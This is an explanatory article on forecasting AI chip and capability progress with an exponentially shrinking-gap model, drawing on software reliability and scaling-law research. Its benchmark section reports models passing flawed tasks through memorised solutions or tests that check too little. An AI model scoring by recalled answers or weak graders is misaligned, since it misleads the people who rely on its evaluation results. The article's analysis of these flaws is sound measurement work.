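# Forecasting AI hardware and capability with an exponentially shrinking gap

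## A gap that shrinks by the same fraction each year

Technological forecasters try to predict how well some kind of machine will perform at a future date, usually by extending its past record with a growth formula. One of the simpler formulas suits technologies whose performance has a limit. The forecaster sets a target value, measures how far the best existing system falls short of it, and assumes that this gap shrinks by the same fraction every year. A gap of 40 units that shrinks by a quarter each year falls to 30, then to 22.5, then to about 16.9. Market researchers have long used this curve for the spread of consumer goods, and forecasters can also try it on AI chips and the abilities of AI systems.

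The gap is the target value minus the current best value, in a stated unit. The target can be a limit, which nothing can exceed, such as full marks in an exam, or a milestone that systems can pass, such as the average human score. The shrinking-gap model is the assumption that the gap falls by a constant fraction per unit of time.

### The equation

Write G for the gap and t for the time in years. The model is

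dG/dt = −kG

The left side is the speed at which the gap changes, and the minus sign makes it shrink. The equation makes that speed proportional to the gap that remains, so a gap half as wide closes half as fast. The number k is the rate constant, the proportional speed of closing per year. Dividing both sides by G and integrating from a starting gap G0 gives ln G = ln G0 − kt, where ln is the natural logarithm, and hence

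G(t) = G0·e^(−kt)

Performance is the target minus the gap. With L for the target and P0 for the performance at the start,

P(t) = L − (L − P0)·e^(−kt)

The half-life is the time the gap takes to halve. Setting e^(−kt) equal to one half gives a half-life of (ln 2)/k, or about 0.693/k. It is the same from any starting point on the curve.

Suppose the best system scores 40 out of 100 on a test, leaving a gap of 60 points, and the gap has a half-life of 2 years. The gap is then 30 points after 2 years, 15 after 4 and 7.5 after 6, so the score rises to 70, 85 and 92.5. The rate constant is 0.693/2, or about 0.347 per year, but the gap shrinks by 1 − e^(−0.347), or 29.3%, each year because the closing slows during the year. Quoting "the rate" without specifying which number can mislead readers by several percentage points.

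Statisticians call this curve the modified exponential. The forecasting chapter *Growth Models* writes it as Y = K − ab^t, where K is the "saturation level" and b is a number below 1 (it equals e^(−k) when t is in years). Rearranging and taking logarithms gives ln(K − Y) = ln a + t·ln b. A plot of the logarithm of the gap against time should therefore be a straight line with slope −k, which gives a quick visual check on whether the model suits the data.

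Mathematics teachers usually call this growth to a limit. The university text *Growth and decay to a limit* stresses that the curve has three parameters, so finding the rate takes a later observation as well as a starting value and a limit. In its example, a bacterial culture has 300 cells at the first count, 600 cells half an hour later and an apparent limit of 4,000. The gap shrank from 3,700 to 3,400 in half an hour, so the rate k is ln(3,700/3,400)/0.5, or about 0.17 per hour. The formula's predictions for the next day therefore depend on one half-hour in which the gap shrank by 8%. Forecasts made early in a technology's life often rely on similarly limited data.

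### Waiting times

To find when the gap will have shrunk to some small size ε (the tolerance), set G0·e^(−kt) equal to ε and solve for t:

T = ln(G0/ε)/k

In the example with a gap of 60 points and a half-life of 2 years, the gap takes ln 60/0.347, or about 11.8 years, to shrink to 1 point and about 18.5 years to shrink to a tenth of a point. Each further halving takes another 2 years, however small the gap already is.

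The curve never reaches its limit, because e^(−kt) approaches zero but never equals it. With a tolerance of ε = 0, the formula therefore gives an infinite wait. In the text's bacterial example, the culture is described as having levelled off at its limit of 4,000 cells by 18 hours, but the formula gives 3,824 cells at that hour. Treating that as close enough implies an unstated tolerance of about 4%. A forecast that a technology "will reach its limit in 2035" also depends on an unstated tolerance, and changing that tolerance moves the date by years.

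An error in the rate constant k affects the waiting time more than a proportionally equal error in the starting gap, because the waiting time varies inversely with k but only logarithmically with the starting gap. In the example, if the true starting gap were 72 points instead of 60, the gap would take about half a year longer to shrink to 1 point. If the true k were a fifth lower than the estimate, it would take three years longer.

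### Limits and milestones

The other way to get a definite date is to ask about a milestone below the limit. For a milestone M, the forecaster keeps measuring the gap from the limit L and asks when that gap will have fallen to L − M:

T = ln((L − P0)/(L − M))/k

With a limit of 100, a current score of 40 and a half-life of 2 years, the best system passes a human score of 90 after about 5.2 years. The human score has no effect on the system's rate of improvement, so the system keeps improving after passing 90.

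A forecaster who uses the human score as L gets a very different answer from the same half-life. The gap becomes 50 points, the curve flattens out just below 90, and the best system takes 11.3 years to come within one point of the human score. In the other calculation, it passes that score in 5.2 years. The mistake isn't visible in the arithmetic. The shrinking-gap formula treats any value of L as a limit that can't be passed, and human performance is seldom such a limit for machines. Milestones are still reasonable targets, and people often care about them more than about limits, but anyone who measures a gap from a milestone needs a separate reason to expect progress to slow down there.

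### Why this is not exponential growth

An exponentially shrinking gap is easy to confuse with exponential growth because both formulas contain a constant percentage and a power of e. In exponential growth, performance P rises by a constant factor each year, following dP/dt = gP, where g is the growth rate. The yearly gains keep getting larger, and the formula contains no limit. In the shrinking-gap model, dP/dt = k(L − P), so the gains get smaller as performance approaches the limit L. Progress is therefore fastest at the start. In the test example, the gains in the first four years are 17.6, 12.4, 8.8 and 6.2 points.

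*Growth Models* compares the two curves for the share of American households with a television set. Both start at 9% in 1950 and pass through 85% in 1959, and the shrinking-gap curve has a limit of 99%. The last column gives the actual share.

| Year | Shrinking gap (%) | Gain in that year | Exponential growth (%) | Gain in that year | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 9.0 | | 9.0 | | 9.0 |
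| 1951 | 25.8 | 16.8 | 11.6 | 2.6 | 23.5 |
| 1953 | 50.6 | 11.1 | 19.0 | 4.2 | 44.7 |
| 1956 | 73.0 | 6.0 | 40.2 | 8.9 | 71.8 |
| 1959 | 85.0 | 3.2 | 85.0 | 18.8 | 85.9 |
| 1960 | 87.6 | 2.6 | 109.1 | 24.1 | 87.1 |
| 1965 | 95.0 | 0.9 | 379.8 | 83.9 | 92.6 |

The exponential curve for television ownership reaches 109% of homes by 1960. The shrinking-gap curve fits well, but that is weaker evidence than it looks, because the exercise was done decades after the event and its 1959 value is within a percentage point of the actual one. The table shows clearly how the two curves cross. The chapter calls the shrinking gap the best case and exponential growth the worst case, which is correct between the two fixed points but wrong after the second. For someone who knows today's value and has a firm expectation for 1959, a shrinking gap gives a higher forecast for 1955 than exponential growth does,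 and a much lower one for 1965. Other curves, such as the S-shaped logistic, speed up first and slow down later, and over a short stretch of data they can resemble either of these two.

### The quantities that AI forecasters measure

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI systems run on. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper processors, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples. A chip's speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part) it can perform per second. The fastest chip in *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older Epoch AI survey, could perform about 90 trillion per second on 32-bit numbers. Each design has a top speed, and physics limits what a chip of a given size and power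 can do, but the FLOP/s scale has no maximum, unlike a percentage scale.

Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the bit width of the numbers it processes (how many binary digits each one has), adding this up over all the chips sold in a quarter, and dividing by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. The result rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024 and roughly 100% a year after that. The speeds come from specification sheets, and real workloads can run well below them. Physics alone doesn't set a ceiling on performance per dollar, because the price includes the seller's profit margin.

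Performance per watt is a chip's speed divided by its electrical power. A watt is one joule per second, so this is the number of operations the chip performs per joule. Physics affects how high that number can go for a given kind of chip. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the recent improvement at roughly 40% a year.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, not the number per second. Epoch AI estimates about 5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. It is a measure of input rather than capability, and it is limited by money, electricity and the supply of chips, all of which change over time.

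A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a system's score is usually the percentage it gets right, which cannot exceed 100%. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) selected 435 benchmarks with measures bounded between 0% and 100% and restated every result as an error rate, which is the gap to a perfect score. Epoch AI publishes a composite scale of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, that has no maximum. The highest score on this index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, which fits neither exponential growth nor a gap that shrinks by the same fraction each year.

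The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. To find it, testers time skilled people on each task, fit a curve to the model's success rate against those times, and read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Most of the tasks are in software, and METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. The definition sets no upper limit, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

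A forecaster can set a milestone for the time horizon, say 160 hours, about a month of work. If the horizon is 10 hours and keeps doubling, the gap to that milestone goes from 150 hours to 140, 120, 80 and then zero. It shrinks by 7%, 14%, 33% and then 100% per doubling, not by a constant fraction. For a quantity in steady exponential growth like this, the shrinking-gap model would forecast a slowdown near the milestone, where the growth in hours is fastest.

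### Questions to settle before using the model

1. What is the target, and can anything exceed it? If it is a milestone, the forecaster should say what limit lies beyond it, or why progress should slow down at the milestone itself.
2. In which unit does the gap lose a constant fraction? When performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, the cost of an operation falls by about a third a year towards zero, so one set of facts is exponential growth in one unit and a shrinking gap in the other.
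3. What does t count? In the equation it is calendar time. Erdil and Sevilla let the size of improvements depend on how many records had gone before, and forecasts on that clock give no dates until someone also predicts how often records will fall.
4. Which observations fix the rate constant, and how exact are they? METR gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction for time horizons, and wider ones for recent models.
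5. Why should the rate constant stay the same over the years of the forecast?
6. How close to the target counts as arrival?
7. Would another curve fit the same data as well, and at what date would the two forecasts differ by enough to tell which was wrong?

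## Why a gap might shrink at a constant rate

A straight line on a plot of the logarithm of the gap shows that the gap has shrunk at a constant rate so far, but gives no reason to expect the same rate next year. One possible reason comes from software testing, where the gap is the number of faults remaining as engineers remove them one by one. Another comes from machine learning, where errors fall slowly as computing power grows very fast. Both arguments lead to the shrinking-gap model but rest on assumptions that often fail.

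### Independent faults

Suppose a program falls short of its target because it contains N separate faults, each of which matters equally. Engineers search all the time and repair each fault when they find it. Suppose also that every remaining fault has the same chance, k·dt, of turning up in a short interval dt, however long it has stayed hidden and whichever other faults have gone. A given fault then survives the interval with probability 1 − k·dt. Over a longer time t these probabilities multiply, and as the intervals get shorter the product approaches e^(−kt). The expected number of faults left is

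G(t) = N·e^(−kt)

This is the shrinking-gap model with N as the starting gap. The engineers work as hard in the last week as in the first, but they find fewer faults because fewer remain.

If there are 200 faults and the engineers have a 10% chance of finding each remaining one in any week, they find about 20 in the first week and 7 in the eleventh. About 70 faults remain after 10 weeks and between 8 and 9 after 30. These are averages, and chance causes larger percentage differences from them as the gap shrinks. The standard deviation is about a tenth of the remaining number at 10 weeks and about a third at 30.

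In 1979 Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto built a model of software testing on this argument. In the notation used here, the expected number of faults discovered by time t is N(1 − e^(−kt)). Engineers fit this curve to the record of discoveries to get N, then subtract the number of faults already found to estimate how many are left for customers to run into.

Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, tried this on four software releases at Tandem Computers. Of the nine models Wood compared, the Goel–Okumoto curve gave the most stable estimates and the best predictions. It predicted 33 remaining defects for the first release, 33 for the second and third together, and 10 for the fourth. Tandem counted 34, 28 and 9 in the first year of use. The agreement is close, but Wood had to adjust the data or the method for each release, including a two-stage version for the second and third. A fixed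 method would probably have done worse.

Wood also tried measuring t by calendar time, by the number of test cases, and by processor time, which is the time computers spent running the tests. Only processor time gave credible results. The number of test cases was a poor measure because some of Tandem's test suites ran 100 tests in an hour, while other, more demanding tests took 24 hours. So the rate was roughly constant per hour of processor time, not per week. If E is the total effort so far and κ is the rate per unit of effort, the model is G = N·e^(−κE), and the gap shrinks at a constant rate in calendar time only if effort per year is steady.

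Engineers usually fit the curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. With most models, these estimates approach the true values as data accumulate. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) proves that the estimates for this model don't, however long the observation period. The program has a finite number of faults, so a longer test adds fewer and fewer observations. If testers have found 95 of 100 faults, they can make at most five more observations.

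The derivation also assumes that repairs work and that nobody adds new faults. If each repair has a probability p of creating a new fault, the gap still shrinks exponentially, but at the lower rate k(1 − p). If new features add r faults a week, the gap levels off at r/k instead of zero. In the example, two new faults a week would leave the gap at about 19 faults. The failure rate can also jump when people start using a program differently. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, describe a program with several separate modes of use, where switching to a new mode exposes faults that the earlier use could not trigger. The jumps average out only after users have been through all the modes.

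Factory managers have also measured half-lives for defect rates, which the later section on the historical record covers. For both factories and software, the least realistic assumption is that every fault is equally easy to find. Real bugs differ greatly in how often they show up. In commercial software with many users, most of the benefit of preventive repairs comes from fixing a fairly small number of bugs that show up often and are found early.

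### Power-law returns to a growing input

A gap can also shrink because people keep putting more of some resource into closing it. Suppose the gap follows a power law in the total input C:

G = B·C^(−a)

Here B and a are positive constants. Each doubling of C multiplies the gap by 2^(−a), whatever the starting level. With a = 0.15, a doubling removes about 10% of the gap, and halving the gap takes about 102 times as much input.

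Now let the input grow g-fold a year, so that C = C0·g^t. Substituting gives

G(t) = G0·g^(−at) = G0·e^(−(a·ln g)t)

The rate constant is k = a·ln g and the half-life is ln 2/(a·ln g). Each additional unit of input reduces the gap by less, but the input grows fast enough to offset this exactly, so the gap shrinks by the same fraction every year.

| Input growth per year | Rate constant (a = 0.15) | Half-life (years) |
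|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.104 | 6.7 |
| 4.2-fold | 0.215 | 3.2 |
| 5-fold | 0.241 | 2.9 |
| 10-fold | 0.345 | 2.0 |
| 15-fold | 0.406 | 1.7 |

The half-life depends on the logarithm of the growth rate g, so a large error in g has a limited effect. Tripling growth from 5-fold to 15-fold shortens the half-life by only about 40%. An error in the exponent a has a larger effect. At 5-fold growth, the half-life is 4.3 years if a is 0.10 and 2.2 years if a is 0.20.

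The same algebra connects two rules about the cost of technology. Under Wright's law, cost falls as a power of cumulative production, and under the generalised form of Moore's law, it falls exponentially with time. When production grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially with time under both laws, which makes them harder to compare on held-out data.

Language models are the main AI example. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average penalty for its predictions, and the penalty is larger when the model assigned a lower probability to the token that actually came next. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

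L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In this formula L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants. E now stands for the irreducible loss rather than effort. This is the loss even a perfect model would have, because the words so far don't fully determine the next one. E is therefore a limit, and L − E is the gap.

Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a given amount of compute has to divide it between a larger model and more data. Under the best division, both reducible terms fall as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β). If α and β are both 0.3, that exponent is −0.15. This value is a working assumption, and a real forecast should use the exponent for the models and data in question. If the developer divides compute differently, the two terms shrink at different rates and their sum is no longer exactly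 exponential.

The irreducible loss, E, is hard to estimate, so Ho and colleagues set it to zero in most of their fits. They found that this made no practical difference to their doubling times, but the choice of E does affect the rate constant of a gap. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.7, the gap shrinks by 10% when E is zero and by 23% when E is 1.7.

Epoch AI found that training compute for models among the ten largest at release grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, though growth slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. For leading language models since 2020, the rate is fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.1 to 7.3. With a = 0.15, that interval gives a half-life between 2.3 and 4.1 years. Epoch AI also checked how well steady growth would have predicted a later model. Growth of 4-fold to 5-fold a year from GPT-3 in 2020 gives between 1×10^25 and 3×10^25 FLOP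 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2×10^25 FLOP.

Better algorithms add to this by letting developers reach the same loss with less compute. Ho and colleagues analysed over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. With physical compute growing 5-fold a year, "effective compute" grows about 14-fold a year, close to the last row of the table. But the 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a half-life of the gap between 0.8 and 2.3 years.

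Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and estimated faster algorithmic gains, though their result was broadly consistent with earlier work. They also modelled benchmark scores as an S-shaped function of ability, in which the same improvement adds many points in the middle of the scale and few near either end. A constant half-life for the loss therefore doesn't imply a constant half-life for the errors on a benchmark.

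The evidence that the rate is constant is weaker than the evidence that progress has been fast. Ho and colleagues built a steady exponential gain from algorithms into their equation, so its good fit isn't independent evidence that the gain is steady. When they tested for a change of pace, progress appeared clearly faster after the start of 2017, but other cut-off years made little difference, and they describe the test as statistically underpowered. They also tried versions in which the exponents change over time. These explained 88% to 91% of the variation in data left out of the fit, compared with about 91% for the preferred version. If the exponents do change, k changes with them.

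### When the input stops growing

The constant rate in this model depends on effective compute continuing to grow. If growth falls from 5-fold to 2-fold a year, the gap's half-life rises from 2.9 to 6.7 years. If each training run uses only as much effective compute as the one before, the gap stops shrinking.

An intermediate case is an input that accumulates at a steady speed, as when a laboratory keeps the same computers running on one task and adds up all the operations. Then C = C0(1 + ct), where c is the yearly addition as a fraction of the starting total, and

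G(t) = G0·(1 + ct)^(−a)

The decline is now a power law in time, and its rate, ac/(1 + ct), falls every year. Suppose the input has been growing 5-fold a year and its yearly addition then freezes at the current level, which makes c equal to ln 5, or 1.61. The gap initially keeps shrinking at a rate of 0.241 a year, but a year later the rate is 0.093. After ten years about 65% of the gap remains, compared with 9% if the input had kept growing exponentially. Halving the gap from its size at the freeze takes 62 years instead of 2.9.

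Progress in algorithms could partly offset such a stop. If physical compute per training run stayed flat and algorithms kept improving 2.8-fold a year, the gap's half-life would be about 4.4 years. The half-life could be longer, since Ho and colleagues warn that some recent innovations may bring little or no benefit at small scale. Algorithmic progress that depends on larger training runs would slow if those runs stopped growing.

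### Unequal faults

Return to the stock of faults, with steady effort, but let half the faults have k = 1 per year and the other half k = 0.1. Each half shrinks exponentially. The total is

G(t) = 0.5·e^(−t) + 0.5·e^(−0.1t)

as a fraction of the starting gap, and no single rate constant fits it.

| Year | Gap left at end of year (%) | Easy faults as share of the gap (%) | Measured k for that year |
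|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6 | 28.9 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 47.7 | 14.2 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 39.5 | 6.3 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 34.4 | 2.7 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 30.7 | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 27.6 | 0.4 | 0.11 |

At any moment the measured rate is the average of the rates of the remaining faults. The easy faults are found first, so the average falls even though no individual fault has become harder to find. Extrapolating the first year's rate would leave 6.6% of the gap after six years, but the true figure is 27.6%. By then almost all the remaining faults are hard to find, so the gap shrinks exponentially again, at about 0.1 a year.

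The unit of the gap matters here as well. The table counts faults, but a user cares more about failures. If k also measures how often a fault causes a failure, the easy faults cause most of the failures. After three years 40% of the faults remain, but the failure rate is down to 11% of its starting value. Two engineers could correctly give very different half-lives for the same program if one counted faults and the other measured the failure rate.

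Real faults come in more than two kinds. Suppose their rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities with a shape parameter s and a scale parameter b. Its mean is sb, and its density at rate k is proportional to k^(s−1)·e^(−k/b). To get the expected gap, multiply this density by the survival probability e^(−kt) and integrate over all k. The two exponentials combine into e^(−k(t+1/b)), which has the same form as the original with 1/b replaced by t + 1/b. The integral is therefore

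G(t) = G0·(1 + bt)^(−s)

This is an exact power law in 1 + bt. Its rate constant starts at the mean, sb, and falls as sb/(1 + bt). With s = 1 and b = 0.5 per year, the gap halves in 2 years, then takes another 4 years to halve again and another 8 to halve a third time.

*Power laws of learning and forgetting* presents this result for students who learn at different speeds and proves that only the gamma distribution gives exactly this power law. The average stays exactly exponential only if all the rates are identical. Other distributions of rates can come close to a power law. If the rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the average soon approaches a curve proportional to 1/t. If the lowest rate is well above zero and the range is narrow, the average stays close to an exponential. A forecaster can therefore still assume a constant rate if the faults differ slightly in difficulty,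 but not if there is a long tail of very hard ones.

Bishop and Bloomfield found an upper bound on the expected failure rate that doesn't require knowing the distribution. A fault that causes λ failures per unit of use survives a time t with probability e^(−λt), so it contributes λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate. Faults with a high λ have probably been removed by then, and faults with a low λ contribute little even if they remain. The contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et). A program with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et), whatever the faults' values of λ.

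Bishop and Bloomfield compared this bound with data from an experiment called PODS, in which testers ran three programs side by side and found 31 distinct faults. After 10,000 test cycles, the bound implies an average of at least 877 cycles between failures. Most of the observed times to failure were longer than the bound required. The bound is a worst case, not a best estimate, but using it doesn't require extrapolating a past rate. They think the usual growth models work over the short term but lose their predictive power when the usage time is orders of magnitude longer than the record.

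### The dispute over practice curves

People get faster at a task as they practise, with large gains early and small ones later. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether an exponential or a power law describes this better. Under an exponential law, each extra trial removes a constant proportion r of the remaining possible improvement. Under a power law, that proportion falls with practice and is r/n on trial n.

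*Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes how psychologists changed their view of how performance improves with practice. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom averaged participants' results in each of 15 data sets and found that a power function fitted every set better than an exponential. Many psychologists came to treat the power law as a law of behaviour. In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted curves separately for each person and condition across 17 data sets, and the exponential fitted better in most cases. Averaging had misled the earlier researchers, because fast and slow learners all contribute to the early improvement in an average, but only the slow ones are still improving later.

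*Power laws of learning and forgetting* simulates students who each follow a noiseless exponential learning curve, at speeds drawn from a gamma distribution. Once the average included more than a few students, a power function fitted it better than an exponential did. The same argument applies to a single student who learns many items of unequal difficulty. It would also apply to an AI benchmark if performance improves at different rates on different tasks, because the overall score is an average over the tasks.

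Evans and colleagues reanalysed the 17 data sets and added another with sudden improvements, using methods that penalise a formula for being too flexible. In a clear majority of the experimental tasks, they favoured a delayed exponential over a simple one. In a delayed exponential, learning starts slowly, speeds up and then approaches its limit at a constant rate. The rate starts at r/(τ + 1) and climbs towards r, where τ determines the size of the delay. With τ = 9, the first measurements would show a rate that is a tenth of its eventual value. An early estimate of k can therefore be too low because learning is delayed, or too high because the easy faults are fixed first.

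### Unequal faults with growing effort

Growth in effort can explain why a technology might show a constant rate for long even though its faults differ so much. Suppose the faults have gamma-distributed rates per unit of effort, so that the gap after a total effort E is G0·(1 + bE)^(−s). If E grows g-fold a year and bE is already much larger than 1, the gap shrinks in proportion to g^(−st), which is exponential in time with k = s·ln g. This is the same formula as for power-law returns, with s in place of a. Models that treat each new record as the best of many random attempts can also produce power laws in effort, and they are discussed alongside the tests on held-back data.

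| | Steady effort per year | Total effort grows g-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal faults | Gap shrinks at a constant rate | Rate constant itself grows g-fold a year |
| Gamma-distributed faults | Power law in time, with a falling rate | Gap approaches a constant rate, k = s·ln g |

A constant k can therefore come from equal faults under steady effort or from very unequal faults under fast-growing effort. Both produce the same curve, so telling them apart requires records of effort, such as spending, staff or computing power. In the second case, k stays constant only while effort keeps growing fast. For language modelling, projecting a constant k means assuming that compute or algorithmic efficiency will keep growing exponentially, so a forecast of slower compute growth affects the projected date at which the gap reaches a given size.

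## Choosing the target and fitting the curve

A forecaster with good reason to expect a constant rate still has to choose a unit, a target and a set of records before fitting the curve. Two people can start from the same data, choose differently and get dates decades apart.

### The unit

Suppose the energy that the best chip uses per operation halves every two years. In joules per operation, this is an exponentially shrinking gap with a target of zero and a half-life of two years. In operations per joule, the chip's efficiency doubles every two years, which is exponential growth without a limit. The two measures are reciprocals, so both descriptions fit equally well, and more years of the same trend can't favour either.

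The two descriptions come apart only if the energy has a floor F above zero. The shrinking-gap model is then

E(t) = F + (E0 − F)·e^(−kt)

and the operations per joule are

1/E(t) = (1/F) / (1 + ((E0 − F)/F)·e^(−kt))

The second equation is a logistic curve with a limit of 1/F. It starts like exponential growth and ends like a shrinking gap. Its inflection point comes when the energy has fallen to twice the floor. Modeling energy as a shrinking gap is therefore equivalent to modeling efficiency as a logistic curve.

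The table starts from 100 units of energy per operation and compares a floor of zero with a floor of 5 units. Efficiency is operations per unit of energy, relative to year 0.

| Year | Energy, no floor | Energy, floor of 5 | Efficiency, no floor | Efficiency, floor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | 52.5 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 25 | 28.8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 10.9 | 16 | 9.1 |
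| 12 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 64 | 15.4 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 256 | 18.6 |

The floor is almost impossible to see in the first four years. A forecaster who ignored it and fitted a half-life of 2.2 years would match the year 4 figure exactly and miss the year 2 figure by about 2%. For year 10, that fit would give 4.4 units of energy instead of the true 8.0.

The same data flattens out when plotted as energy per operation and gets steeper when plotted as operations per joule. Neither shape is evidence of a slowdown or of runaway progress, since a forecaster can choose the plot that suits either argument. To argue for a slowdown, a forecaster has to show that energy per operation has a floor and that the technology is near it.

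Logarithmic units cause a different mistake. If the energy is 100 times the floor, the gap is 99 floors wide, and three halvings bring the energy down to 50.5, 25.8 and then 13.4 times the floor. Halving the same gap measured as two orders of magnitude gives 10, 3.2 and 1.8 times the floor. "The gap halves every two years" is therefore a forecast only if the unit is specified. The best unit is usually one in which there is a reason to expect the gap to shrink at a constant rate, such as the number of faults in a program or the reducible loss of a language model.

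### Physical limits and score ceilings

A physical limit is the safest kind of target, though it may hold only for one kind of device. It can also be too far away to affect the forecast much. If a chip uses 1,000 times the minimum energy, replacing the minimum with zero changes the gap by a tenth of a percent, and the energy takes nearly seven half-lives to fall to ten times the minimum. Until then, the forecast is nearly the same as an ordinary exponential trend.

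Test scores have a nearer ceiling, which is below 100% because some questions have wrong answer keys or broken graders. If the grader rejects every correct answer on a fraction f of the questions, a system that gets everything right scores 100(1 − f)%.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), an update in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Errors had affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. If every error had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, the maximum score on the old version would have been 58%. The true maximum was probably higher, since an error in a problem doesn't always make the expected answer wrong. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings largely unchanged.

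A correction like this puts a false jump into a series. Suppose 20% of a test's questions are faulty and a system can answer 70% of the sound ones, so it scores 56%. When someone fixes the faulty questions, the same system scores 70%, and its gap from 100% falls from 44 points to 30 without any progress in AI. With a half-life of 17 months, that drop would look like more than nine months of progress. Forecasters can avoid this by rerunning the old systems on the corrected test or starting a new series.

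SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each taken from a real fault or request in open-source software. A model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, most often tests that required details the problem didn't mention, such as a particular function name.

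That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the set. o3 could consistently solve the other 362 problems, so they were at least passable, and the implied ceiling is about 83.6%. The record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. The gap to 100% fell from 25.1 to 19.1 points, a half-life of 15 months, while the gap to 83.6% fell from 8.7 to 2.7 points, a half-life of three and a half months. The choice of target therefore determines whether the same six-point gain looks like steady progress with a long way to go or progress that is close to its ceiling.

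A model can score above 83.6% if it has seen the answers, because it can then pass even the unfair tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the problem statement didn't clearly ask for it. All the frontier models that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory.

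OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with human checks marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers marked 249. If models could pass only the sound tasks, the highest possible pass rate would be 72.6% by the first count and 65.9% by the second. But the best pass rate had already reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. The best model therefore passed about 587 tasks, of which at most 482 were sound by the engineers' count, so it must have passed at least 105 tasks that they considered broken.

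Part of the explanation is that some faults raise scores. Tests that check too little let incomplete fixes pass, and the engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. A count of faulty questions therefore gives a ceiling only if someone has also separated the faults that raise scores from those that lower them. Where nobody has, the forecaster should try several ceilings and discard any that a legitimate record score has already exceeded.

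### Human level and Hanson's survey

Human level is a milestone with more than one possible value. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. One person taking the whole exam would presumably score far lower, because nobody is an expert in every subject.

Between 2012 and 2017, the economist Robin Hanson informally asked about 15 AI researchers, each with at least 20 years in a subfield, how much of the distance to human abilities their subfield had covered in the previous 20 years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* reports that they generally answered less than 10%. Hanson's own estimate, for the work on probability that he knew best, was 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration.

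AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* converted the answers into dates by assuming a constant rate of progress. An answer of 5% in 20 years, for example, implies 400 years for all of the progress. The median was 372 years from 2020.

Constant speed is only one way to read such an answer. Suppose a researcher said in 2012 that the field had covered 10% of the distance since 1992. At constant speed, the remaining 90% takes nine times as long as the first 10%, or 180 years. If the field closes a constant fraction of the remaining gap, that fraction is 10% per 20 years, which gives a half-life of 132 years and no arrival date without a tolerance. If the speed doubles every d years, the time still needed is

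T = d·log₂(1 + 9·(1 − 2^(−20/d)))

| Assumption | Years after 2012 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Constant fraction of the gap, until 1% of the 1992 distance is left | 854 | 2866 |
| Constant fraction of the gap, until 10% is left | 417 | 2429 |
| Constant speed | 180 | 2192 |
| Speed doubles every 20 years | 49 | 2061 |
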